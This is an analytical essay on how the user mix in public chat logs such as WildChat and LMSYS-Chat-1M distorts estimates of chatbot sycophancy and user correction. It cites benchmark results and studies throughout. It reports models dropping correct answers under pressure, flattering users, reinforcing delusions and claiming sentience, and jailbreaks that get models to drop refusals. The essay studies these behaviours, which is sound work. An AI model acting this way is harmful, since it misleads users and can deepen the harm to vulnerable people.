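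In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 49% of conversations are with Vicuna-13B, and most of the rest are with other open models. Zheng and colleagues drew 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for a training experiment, so those companies' models account for at least 4.5% of the dataset. Only 7,304 conversations are with GPT-4. If most of them came from battles, which averaged 0.2 follow-up turns, the dataset contains perhaps 1,500 messages in which a user could have disputed something GPT-4 said, too few to show much about how it handled pushback.

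An average over LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore mainly reflects Vicuna's behavior, while an average over WildChat mainly reflects GPT-3.5's. The two datasets could differ in sycophancy because of the models, even if the users behaved identically.

### A new model can look like new users

In April and May 2023, moderation tools flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies in WildChat than of the users' messages. After June, the share of flagged replies fell sharply to below the users' share. The WildChat paper attributes this to OpenAI's model update on 27 June.

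The monthly number of toxic replies can fall even if users keep sending the same prompts, so a drop alone doesn't show that erotica writers left or that jailbreak testers became less skilled. The same is true of Creo and colleagues' jailbreak success rate, which depends on toxic replies.

The users may have changed too. People who came for erotica had less reason to return once the model became less willing to write it, and the GPT-4 chatbot went offline at about the same time. To check, researchers could compare messages sent to GPT-3.5 before and after the update from the same hashed addresses. If those users kept asking for the same things but got fewer toxic replies, the update would be the likely cause. LMSYS-Chat-1M also spans the update, but it has no timestamps, so outsiders can't tell which of its GPT-3.5 conversations came before the update.

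The same problem affects studies of user correction. If fewer people disputed GPT-3.5's answers in autumn 2023 than in spring, users might have become more trusting, or the answers might have contained less to dispute.

### Old and new models on the same questions

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same 1,302 multiple-choice questions. It asked each question once on its own and once with an added sentence in which a supposed expert confidently endorsed a wrong option, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct." It counted how often each model gave the expert's wrong answer.

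*CausalT5k* (2026) recorded a model's answers to questions about cause and effect, then pressured the model to change them. The table compares the results of both tests. The middle column is calculated from counts that Celebi and colleagues published, and covers only questions the model answered correctly without the expert's claim.

| Model | Gave the expert's wrong answer (PARROT) | Dropped a right answer for the expert's (PARROT) | Dropped a right answer under pressure (CausalT5k) |
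|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 74% | 38% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 7% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 6% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 0.6% | 13% (GPT-5.2) |

On PARROT, the models from WildChat's period did much worse than their successors. The first column understates the difference because it includes questions on which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway. That was true of 35 of the 47 times GPT-5 agreed with the expert. GPT-3.5 was 17 times as likely as GPT-5 to give the expert's wrong answer, but about 85 times as likely to switch to it from the right answer. The second ratio is imprecise because GPT-5 switched from the right answer only seven times.

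Some models released in 2025 did almost as badly as GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 nano gave the expert's wrong answer 56% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 51%. Both are small, cheap models, so size seems to matter as well as age.

The CausalT5k results don't show a simple improvement over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped its right answers more than three times as often as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 even became more accurate under pressure, as this formula shows:

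**final accuracy = first accuracy × (1 − share of right answers dropped) + (1 − first accuracy) × share of wrong answers corrected**

GPT-3.5 initially answered 61.8% of questions correctly. It then dropped 20.7% of its right answers and corrected all its wrong ones, ending at 87% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also corrected all its wrong answers, but it had only about ten, and its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27%. A model that changes its answers easily under pressure can therefore score well if it starts with many wrong answers and the pressure pushes it towards the right ones.

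Neither test closely matches what happened in WildChat. In PARROT, the false claim comes with the question, before the model has answered, whereas WildChat users usually objected afterwards. Celebi and colleagues note that SycEval found more agreement when the objection came before the model's answer, so PARROT's rates may overstate how often models gave in to ordinary pushback. They also list GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without version dates, so these may not be the versions WildChat users talked to.

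Neither test included Vicuna. LMSYS trained it only on example conversations and skipped preference alignment, the later stage in which developers train a model on people's choices between replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy was already there after they had learned from examples. Across three benchmarks, they were on average about as sycophantic then as when training ended. So although researchers often blame preference alignment for sycophancy, skipping it may not have made Vicuna less sycophantic than ChatGPT.

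On factual questions, the models gave in even more often before they had seen any example conversations. OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers in 78% of cases at that stage, 61% after training on examples and 68% in its final version. All three models are much newer than Vicuna, so these figures can't be used to estimate its rate, but they make it unsafe to assume that Vicuna's simpler training protected it. Vicuna could also have learned sycophancy from the chatbot replies it was trained on.

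### Has sycophancy fallen since 2023?

A company can change how sycophantic a model is quickly, sometimes without changing the model's name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public concern about sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites this episode as a reason to test models before release. Tests of "GPT-4o" from before, during and after that update could give different results.

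OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a large drop in sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages chosen to elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had used sycophancy scores to train GPT-5, so the improvement may be smaller on tests that define sycophancy differently. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's requests for advice.

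In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, on a measure that includes sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, escalating the drama and giving harmful advice. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back.

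Google's models haven't improved steadily either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Gemini and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Both changes were statistically clear, but the rise was small compared with the variation between individual replies. PARROT shows that the choice of model within a generation can matter more than the generation. From 2.0 to 2.5, Gemini Flash went from adopting 21% of wrong claims to 17%, while the smaller Flash-Lite went from 23% to 51%.

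The broadest comparison over time found no improvement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 54 models from eight companies for advice on 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Each message said which way the user was leaning, and another model counted the points for and against that choice in the reply. All 54 models gave more points in favour than against. The first few models were moderately less one-sided than later ones. Since 2024, one-sidedness has risen only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance.

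The scoring may partly explain why the early models appeared less sycophantic. The models were told to reply in about two sentences, and roughly a quarter of the replies contained no points on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann scored these replies as evenly balanced. If the earliest models gave more of them than later models did, their scores would understate their sycophancy.

Sycophancy remains common in newer models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn conversations in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy tests, and five of the eight failed about half or more. These rates aren't comparable with PARROT's 4% for GPT-5, because the two studies use different questions and define failure differently.

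### Why no single correction factor works

A single correction factor k would work only if it turned the log's rate in each group (rᵢ) into today's rate (rᵢ*):

**rᵢ* = k × rᵢ for every group i**

In other words, sycophancy would have to fall by the same proportion whether people ask about history, share a poem or describe a quarrel. The tests already give different values of k for one narrow behaviour, dropping a right answer. The table takes a hypothetical case in which GPT-3.5 did this in 10% of the disputes in some part of WildChat, and scales that rate by the change from GPT-3.5 to a newer model on each test.

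| Newer model | Scaled using PARROT | Scaled using CausalT5k |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 36% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test results conflict even on whether the logged rate is too high or too low. For praise and personal advice, there isn't a comparable pair of tests. Cheng and colleagues, for example, tested eight models on advice, but not GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Vicuna.

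The target population also uses several models, so even with a perfect correction for each one, a researcher would still need to know how many people use each model and what they use it for.

### Giving way out of ignorance

Older models may accept users' corrections more often partly because they have less factual knowledge. When a model has low confidence in its answer, there is some reason for it to accept a correction, even if the correction turns out to be wrong. In a log, this looks the same as sycophancy, where a model has high confidence in the right answer but drops it to agree with the user.

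Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two. They asked seven models questions on medicine, economics and business, repeating each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4. They then measured how widely the answers varied, using a quantity called entropy:

**H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ**

where pₐ is the share of attempts in which the model gave answer a. If the model always gives the same answer, H is 0, and if it splits evenly between two answers, H is 1. In a separate conversation, the model chose from four options, and the user then suggested a fifth, which was wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to it, averaged over all seven.

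| Questions | Always gave the same answer (H = 0) | Answers varied (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty raised the rate by 11 to 28 percentage points. The effect varied greatly between models. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when it was certain and 77% when it was uncertain, while uncertainty made almost no difference to Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions.

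This could make an older model look more sycophantic than it is. Suppose two models both switch answers on 10.1% of economics questions when they are certain and 37.6% when they aren't. If the newer model is uncertain about 10% of the questions and the older one about 60%, the newer model will switch on 13% overall and the older one on 27%. The older model's rate is about twice as high, even though both respond to pressure the same way when equally certain.

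Guo and colleagues didn't test any model from the logs, so this is only a plausible account of GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. They also compared different questions instead of varying a model's certainty about the same one, and uncertain questions may differ in other ways. A model that always gives the same answer can still be wrong, and they counted every switch whether or not the first answer was right, so their measure includes more than switches away from correct answers.

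Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the sycophancy measured in PARROT. GPT-4 answered 72% of the plain questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 65%, yet GPT-4 adopted 80% of the false claims and GPT-4o mini 18%. GPT-4 also assigned its correct answers an average probability of 87%, so it usually seemed fairly confident in them before it switched to the false ones. The difference between the two models probably comes mainly from how OpenAI trained them to respond to users.

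Knowledge probably matters less for praise and advice, where there is often no fact to know and a poorly informed model can still decline to tell users they were right. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, two Mistral models were the least likely to validate users' feelings, and one of them was among the smallest models tested.

Researchers can't measure uncertainty from a log alone, because it contains only one answer to each question. They would have to ask the original model the same question many times. They can do this for Vicuna, which anyone can download and which produced the answers in about half of LMSYS-Chat-1M. For WildChat, they can do it only if OpenAI keeps the old model versions available.

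### Memory, hidden instructions and the chat interface

The hosted chatbots also had less information about their users than ChatGPT often has now. Each new conversation on the WildChat and LMSYS sites started without any information from earlier ones, while ChatGPT can now use its memory of past conversations. OpenAI began testing memory only in February 2024, so ChatGPT didn't have it either for most of the period the logs cover. The difference matters mainly when researchers use the logs to draw conclusions about today's users.

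Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how such information affects models' replies. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information about a participant, and checked whether each reply acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking. This information was either the participant's full conversation history or a short memory profile summarising it.

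With a memory profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it saw the full history, but didn't change significantly with a profile. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

Some of the increase may come from the length of the conversation rather than from information about the user. When the researchers supplied invented conversations instead of a participant's own, agreement still rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. WildChat's conversations were short, averaging about 2.5 turns.

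The models also adapted their political explanations to participants' views, but only when they could infer those views. GPT-4.1 mini described the politics of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. A typical WildChat conversation contains far less information about the user than two weeks of messages.

For models that react to memory in this way, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M would underestimate the sycophancy that regular users of a personalised chatbot see. PARROT suggests the opposite error for factual disputes. The two errors are unlikely to cancel out, because memory has so far been shown to affect advice and political explanations, while PARROT measured answers to factual questions.

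WildChat's chatbots also probably lacked hidden instructions, which can change how sycophantic a model is. In *FIGS*, telling models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic, but it also made all eight more likely to respond coldly when a user needed sympathy. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of such failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%.

Kirgis and colleagues directly compared the ChatGPT website with the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 on the website, and roughly six times as much or more through the API. The researchers used temporary chats on the website to keep earlier conversations from influencing later ones, so memory is unlikely to explain the difference.

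They also tested one of the API models twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed even though OpenAI hadn't changed the model's name. Researchers who run WildChat's old prompts through a newer model should record the date as well as the model, since the same test may give a different result a few weeks later.

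## How does the mix distort estimates of sycophancy?

No one appears to have published an overall sycophancy rate for WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. The mix of users probably makes undue praise and one-sided personal advice look rarer than they are on mainstream chatbots, because few people in the logs asked the model to judge their work or personal situation. Estimates of how often models give in to pushback could be too high or too low, since people testing the models may dispute correct answers unusually often. In fiction, an LLM judge can also mistake following a user's plot for agreeing with the user.

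### The closest published measurements

Jain and colleagues observed in 2025 that researchers had done little to measure sycophancy in real-world use. Two later studies of WildChat come close to measuring it.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT copies its users' political vocabulary. They listed 60 pairs of terms that American conservatives and liberals tend to use for the same issues, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored each user from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms), and scored ChatGPT's replies the same way. Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point rise in ChatGPT's. The figure barely changed when they compared conversations on the same topic, from the same country and with the same model, but rose to 0.42 when they compared conversations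 from the same hashed address.

ChatGPT's wording clearly tends to match the user's, but this doesn't show how often it is sycophantic. Some of the paired terms, such as "voter fraud" and "voter suppression", refer to different things, so someone who asks about one should get an answer about that one. Comparing conversations on the same topic doesn't solve this, because both terms are about elections. Someone who pastes in an article and asks for a summary will also get the article's vocabulary back.

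Bisbee and colleagues removed conversations in which users explicitly asked for a political viewpoint, since ChatGPT was then following instructions. They regard 0.32 as a lower bound because many users' wording gave little sign of their views. But the true effect may be smaller, because summaries and edits of users' own texts could raise the figure.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had language models label 100,000 English WildChat conversations. One of their 63 labels marks replies that validate the user, and another marks users who seek validation. They don't report how common either label was, but they do report how often two models agreed on each, which is enough for a rough estimate. If A is the share of cases on which the models agreed, κ is Cohen's kappa, and p and q are the shares to which each model applied the label, then

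**p + q − 2pq = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − κ)**

For replies that validate the user, agreement (A) was 0.99 and κ was 0.43, so the models applied the label to about 0.9% of cases on average. Because the published agreement is rounded, the figure could be from 0.4% to 1.3%. The same calculation gives about 3% for users seeking validation.

These aren't sycophancy rates either, because users sometimes deserve validation and a model can drop a correct answer without validating anyone. Potts and Sudhof also excluded explicit and adversarial conversations before sampling. Still, the estimate suggests that open validation is rare in the rest of English WildChat.

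### How many chances does a log contain?

A model can be sycophantic only when the conversation gives it a chance. For each group of conversations, the rate is therefore the product of two numbers:

**sycophancy rate = share of conversations with a chance × share of chances on which the model is sycophantic**

Test designers usually give the model a chance to be sycophantic in every question. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used questions with two possible answers and told the model which one the user favoured. An ordinary assistant chose the user's answer 72% to 80% of the time, when 50% would have been neutral. That result is good evidence of how the model behaves when users state their views, but the overall rate of sycophancy in a log also depends on how often users do so.

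*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) provides the figures to estimate this for political opinions. Zu used language models to find political conversations in three public datasets, including ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared by public link. The last column is the product of the first two.

| | Political conversations | Political conversations in which the user took a position | Share of all conversations |
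|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, to July 2025 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 0.27% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.41% |
| ShareChat | 18.7% | 27.8% | 5.2% |

Even if ChatGPT had agreed with every political opinion in WildChat, only about 0.27% of the conversations would have been sycophantic. In ShareChat, the same behaviour would have produced a rate 19 times as high. A difference in users alone can therefore change the rate this much. ShareChat isn't a better guide to the true rate, because people who publish their conversations aren't typical users.

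Zu's classifier tends to label too many messages as political. Human coders agreed with 77% of its political labels. The number of chances for sycophancy also changes with events. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election, American users' political conversations became more likely to contain an opinion. WildChat's first release ends six months before that election, so it misses this change.

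Requests for personal reassurance also seem scarce. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) showed models 500 prompts from each of several datasets and asked what the user probably wanted. On test sets of personal problems, 26% of the models' guesses included the word "validation". For WildChat, 85% of the prompts fell under a theme the researchers called creative exploration, and another 12% were about writing prompts for AI tools.

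The 85% is far above any estimate of WildChat's fiction share, so the theme must cover much more than stories. These figures are also models' guesses about users, and nobody asked the users. The researchers chose WildChat to represent general use, but people on mainstream chatbots ask for advice more often, so a sample from one of those would probably have included more people looking for reassurance.

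### Fiction that looks like agreement

Most requests for fiction give a model little opportunity to be sycophantic. When a user asks for a scene in which Natsuki goes into labour in the clubroom, the model doesn't have to defend a fact or judge a quarrel. Requests for feedback on a user's own draft are an exception, because the model can overpraise the draft. But WildChat's heaviest fiction users mostly asked the model to write, and in the Australian data, editing and criticism of users' texts were slightly less common than on ChatGPT.

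More fiction should therefore lower all the rates, if the judge recognises it as fiction. Some judge prompts make this hard. The prompt in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing with, validating or adopting the user's premise. A researcher who used that prompt on WildChat could count ordinary stories as sycophantic, because writing a requested story means adopting the user's premise.

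Even an occasional mistake by the judge would cause a large error. Fiction makes up 34% of WildChat's English conversations, so mislabelling one story in ten as sycophantic would add 3.4 percentage points to the sycophancy rate. If each user counted once, fiction's share would fall to 7.1% and the same mistake would add only 0.7 points. Someone comparing the two results might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT was more sycophantic towards heavy users.

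A judge is less likely to make this mistake when it has to identify the user's opinion first. For one measure, Conlon and Schwardmann had a model rate from 1 to 9 how far a chatbot agreed with the participant's stated position. That works when every participant has a position, but a request for a story usually contains none, so a judge rating logged conversations would also need a "not applicable" option.

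Role play is harder to classify because the model may express agreement in character. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models 275 characters to play, presented opinions in forms such as "Don't you agree?", and used keywords and text patterns to score whether each reply agreed. This is a reasonable way to test whether a character changes a model's answers. In WildChat, though, users chose the characters themselves, and someone who asks for an adoring servant has requested the agreement. Keywords can't distinguish a servant character praising his master's plan from an assistant praising a user's real plan.

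### Jailbreaks and dropped refusals

A model that gives instructions for making a weapon after a clever prompt has failed at safety. This isn't sycophancy under the definition used here, because the model hasn't necessarily told the user anything false or flattering.

A successful jailbreak can look like sycophancy when a model refuses at first and complies after the user insists. A judge that checks whether the model held its position would probably flag this conversation as sycophantic. Jailbreak prompts appear in roughly 1% to 2% of conversations in both datasets, so counting every successful one as sycophancy could raise the estimated rate by up to one or two percentage points. That could be a large error, because the true rate may be only a few per cent.

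The effect on comparisons between models could be larger. Nearly a quarter of Vicuna-33B's conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain a flagged user message, compared with 3.2% of Vicuna-13B's. If a judge counted compliance with those requests as sycophancy, Vicuna-33B would look far more sycophantic, even if both models responded identically to mistaken claims and bad poems.

Removing jailbreaks and explicit conversations, as Potts and Sudhof did, avoids these errors but also removes some conversations where the model could be sycophantic. A person writing erotica may ask whether it is any good, and the model can flatter them as it can any other author.

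### Evaluators who plant mistakes

Testers who plant false claims or dispute correct answers give the model more chances to agree with something false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary users dispute a correct answer in 1% of conversations, testers do so in 20%, and the model abandons its answer in half of those disputes. With no testers, the model abandons a correct answer in 0.5% of all conversations. If testers account for a tenth of conversations, the rate rises to 1.45%, nearly three times as high.

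Dividing by the number of disputes instead would give 50% in both cases. But that works only if testers and ordinary users push back in the same way, because models respond differently to different kinds of pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared several kinds on questions that had passed its screening. When the user stated a wrong opinion, Llama 3.1 8B switched to it on 33% of questions, and when the user objected without offering any answer, it changed its answer on 39%. Such objections were the least effective pressure tested on the other two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which changed their answers on 11% and 0.8% of questions. The rate per dispute could therefore differ between a log full of testers typing "Are you sure?" and one in which users explain why they disagree.

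Potts and Sudhof preferred WildChat partly because sites such as Chatbot Arena put users in the role of evaluator. This applies to only part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most battles were too short for testers to dispute an answer, but testers could still deliberately include a false claim in their first message. Anyone testing a model through the site's other two interfaces could both include false claims and dispute answers.

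Some WildChat users may also have been testing the model. Bisbee and colleagues found that many repeat users switched between conservative and liberal vocabulary from one conversation to the next, and suggested that these were enthusiasts stress-testing the model. But several people sharing an IP address would produce the same pattern, as would a student preparing both sides of a debate.

Testers probably lower the rates of undue praise and one-sided advice, because someone using riddles to compare models is unlikely to share a poem they care about or describe a real quarrel with a sister.

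### Programmers and automated prompts

Programming also offers few chances for undue praise or one-sided advice. Its effect on estimates of how often models give way to users is less clear. A programmer who runs the code and reports an error message is usually right, so the model should accept the correction. A judge that sees only the complaint and the apology may label this sycophancy, particularly if it can't run the code.

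Automated prompts normally lower every rate, because they add conversations without adding chances. If a share t of the log consists of such prompts, then

**measured rate = rate among the other conversations × (1 − t)**

In the public WildChat-4.8M file, 39% of conversations are templated. If sycophancy appeared in 5% of the other conversations and in none of the templated ones, the rate for the whole file would be about 3%.

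This assumes that the judge labels the automated replies correctly. If it mislabels one, it may mislabel thousands of similar ones. The Zexy game persona alone accounts for about 6% of the public file, so if a judge consistently labeled its friendly banter as flattery, the estimate would rise by about six percentage points.

The table shows how each group probably affects the measured rate, assuming the judge labels the group's conversations correctly. The group sizes are measured, except for the number of evaluators, which is unknown. The directions of the effects are inferences, because no one has published separate sycophancy rates for these groups in either dataset.

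| Group | Size | Giving way under pushback | Undue praise | Endorsing the user's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction and role play | 34% of English WildChat conversations | Lowers | Lowers, except for users' own drafts | Lowers |
| Jailbreak prompts | About 1% to 2% of both datasets | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers |
| Evaluators | Unknown | Raises | Lowers | Lowers |
| Programming | 14.5% of low-activity WildChat conversations | Unclear | Lowers | Lowers |
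| Templated prompts | 39% of the public WildChat-4.8M file | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers |

Russian and Chinese users aren't in the table because the effect of language varies too much between models to predict a direction.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic can examine the personal conversations that are scarce in the public logs. It randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then selected conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move across the world, and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. This produced 37,657 conversations, about 6% of the filtered sample.

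More than three-quarters of the guidance conversations concerned health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) or personal finance (11%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of them.

The 9% would look very different as a share of all conversations:

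**6% × 9% = 0.54%**

| What the rate covers | Share with sycophancy |
|---|---|
| All conversations, counting only sycophancy in personal guidance | About 0.5% |
| Personal guidance | 9% |
| Personal guidance in which the user pushed back | 18% |
| Guidance on relationships | 25% |
| Guidance on spirituality | 38% |

All of these figures describe the same sample, so a writer could reassure the public by reporting that Claude gave sycophantic guidance in one conversation in 200, or alarm it by reporting that Claude was sycophantic in more than a third of conversations about spirituality.

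The 0.5% is a minimum for sycophancy of all kinds, because Anthropic didn't grade the other 94% of conversations, where Claude may have overpraised essays or accepted false corrections. If Claude was sycophantic in 1% of those, the overall rate would be about 1.5%, and most of the sycophancy would be in conversations Anthropic didn't grade. If it was sycophantic in 5%, the overall rate would be about 5.2%.

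Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back as when they didn't. Anthropic thinks this is because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and gets only the user's side of the story. The grading method probably explains part of the gap. One criterion was whether Claude held its position when challenged, so a conversation with pushback could be marked sycophantic for a reason that didn't apply to the others.

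Anthropic describes two conversations of the kind that a log with little personal guidance would miss. In one, a user asked whether their text messages sounded anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wavered when the user pushed back. In the other, a user wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their intelligence from it. The model gave an excessively flattering answer.

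Anthropic then used the patterns it found to create training examples about relationships. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. For that test, Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic, and had the new model continue them as if the earlier replies were its own. Because this selection was meant to make sycophancy likely, the test's rates shouldn't be compared with the 9%.

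Estimates also depend on how the grader defines sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the ordinary assistant validated the user in 78% of replies to personal questions, and even a version instructed to be objective did so in 50%. These figures include any validation, whereas Anthropic looked for excessive validation or praise. The models and questions also differed, but the looser definition could easily account for much of the gap between 78% and 9%.

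Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read. The company also warns that Claude's users aren't representative of the population. Its 9% therefore can't be treated as the true rate when judging WildChat, but the variation between topics is strong evidence that the mix of conversations affects estimates of sycophancy.

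### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages. They looked for users who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, whereas WildChat accepted anyone who found the site.

The researchers recruited 19 users through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Some of the users had already appeared in news reports. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. By contrast, most conversations in Potts and Sudhof's WildChat sample contain one user message.

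A Gemini model applied 28 labels to the messages. The researchers checked 560 messages by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs (kappa of 0.57) about as closely as theirs matched one another's (0.61). By the model's labels, users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

The 80% therefore describes what happened in severe cases, not how common such cases are or how sycophantic the same chatbots were with everyone else. The 80% is also a share of messages, while Anthropic's 9% is a share of conversations. A conversation with one sycophantic reply out of 50 would count fully towards the 9%, but only one of its 50 replies would count towards the 80%.

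Suppose one user in 10,000 has a log like these, with sycophancy in 80% of the chatbot's messages, and the rate for everyone else is 1%. The average rate per user is still about 1%. But if each harmed user exchanges 20,000 messages and everyone else exchanges 100, about 2.5% of all the chatbot's messages are sycophantic.

These logs also show why researchers can't treat all role play as harmless. One participant repeatedly engaged in sexual role play with a chatbot and pasted the same ritual message into new conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Filtering role play out of WildChat could remove the early stages of a similar case.

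### The same model with two different mixes

To isolate the effect of the mix, suppose the same model is sycophantic in 1% of conversations about creative writing, 2% of those about programming and 6% of the rest. These rates are invented, but the share of conversations in each category is what Hicke and Tomlinson measured for low-activity users of WildChat and Copilot.

| | Invented rate | WildChat share | Contribution | Copilot share | Contribution |
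|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1% | 21.6% | 0.22 points | 3.5% | 0.04 points |
| Programming | 2% | 14.5% | 0.29 points | 5.1% | 0.10 points |
| Everything else | 6% | 63.9% | 3.83 points | 91.4% | 5.48 points |
| **Overall rate** | | | **4.3%** | | **5.6%** |

The model behaves identically in both cases, yet it looks about a quarter less sycophantic in WildChat than in Copilot. A researcher who applied WildChat's 4.3% to Copilot would underestimate the number of sycophantic conversations by 1.3 in every hundred.

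A judge that misreads fiction could reverse the result. If it catches all the real sycophancy but also wrongly flags 10% of the other creative-writing conversations, the measured rate for creative writing rises from 1% to 10.9%. WildChat's overall rate becomes 6.5%, while Copilot's rises only to 6.0%. WildChat then appears to contain more sycophancy than Copilot, although the model hasn't changed. The two overall rates are equal when the judge wrongly flags about 7% of creative-writing conversations.

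The calculation also uses the same sycophancy rate for "everything else" in both logs, but the rates probably differ. That group includes health, where people may want reassurance, and translation, where they rarely do. If the group's rate in WildChat were 4% instead of 6%, WildChat's overall rate would fall to 3.1% even with a perfect judge, and the gap with Copilot would nearly double.

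## How does the mix distort estimates of users correcting the model?

Published estimates of how often users give feedback on a reply range from about 15% to 92% of follow-up turns. Most of this variation comes from differences in which conversations the researchers chose and what they counted as feedback. Users of LMSYS-Chat-1M seem to have told the model it was wrong in only about 5% of follow-up turns, and the rate in WildChat is probably below 17%.

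Programmers raise the correction rate because they are in a good position to catch errors, but story writers lower it because they mostly ask for changes. This mix of users probably raises the broader rate of negative feedback, which includes requests for changes.

### From 15% to 92%

| | Data | Labelled by | Follow-up turns with any feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 223 conversations | Hand | About 15% (estimated below) |
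| *WildReward* | WildChat-4.8M, 10,000 follow-up turns | LLM judge | 18% (17% negative, 1% positive) |
| Liu and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 74 conversations | Hand | 72% |
| Liu and colleagues | WildChat, 34 conversations | Hand | 92% |

Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of 34 first follow-up messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Even allowing for chance in such small samples, the share would be at least about 73% in WildChat and 47% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Something other than chance must explain why both are higher than *WildReward*'s 18%.

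The main distortion comes from how the conversations were chosen. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations from an earlier project, which had selected them because they contained feedback. The 74 conversations have 148 follow-up turns, so if each conversation contains at least one piece of feedback, at least 50% of the follow-up turns must include some.

They describe their WildChat conversations as a random sample, but a random draw of 34 from the whole dataset would include about 20 with no follow-up message from the user. All 34 of theirs had a follow-up, and 29 reached a fourth user message. Conversations often get that long because the user keeps asking for changes, so a sample of long conversations will contain a lot of feedback.

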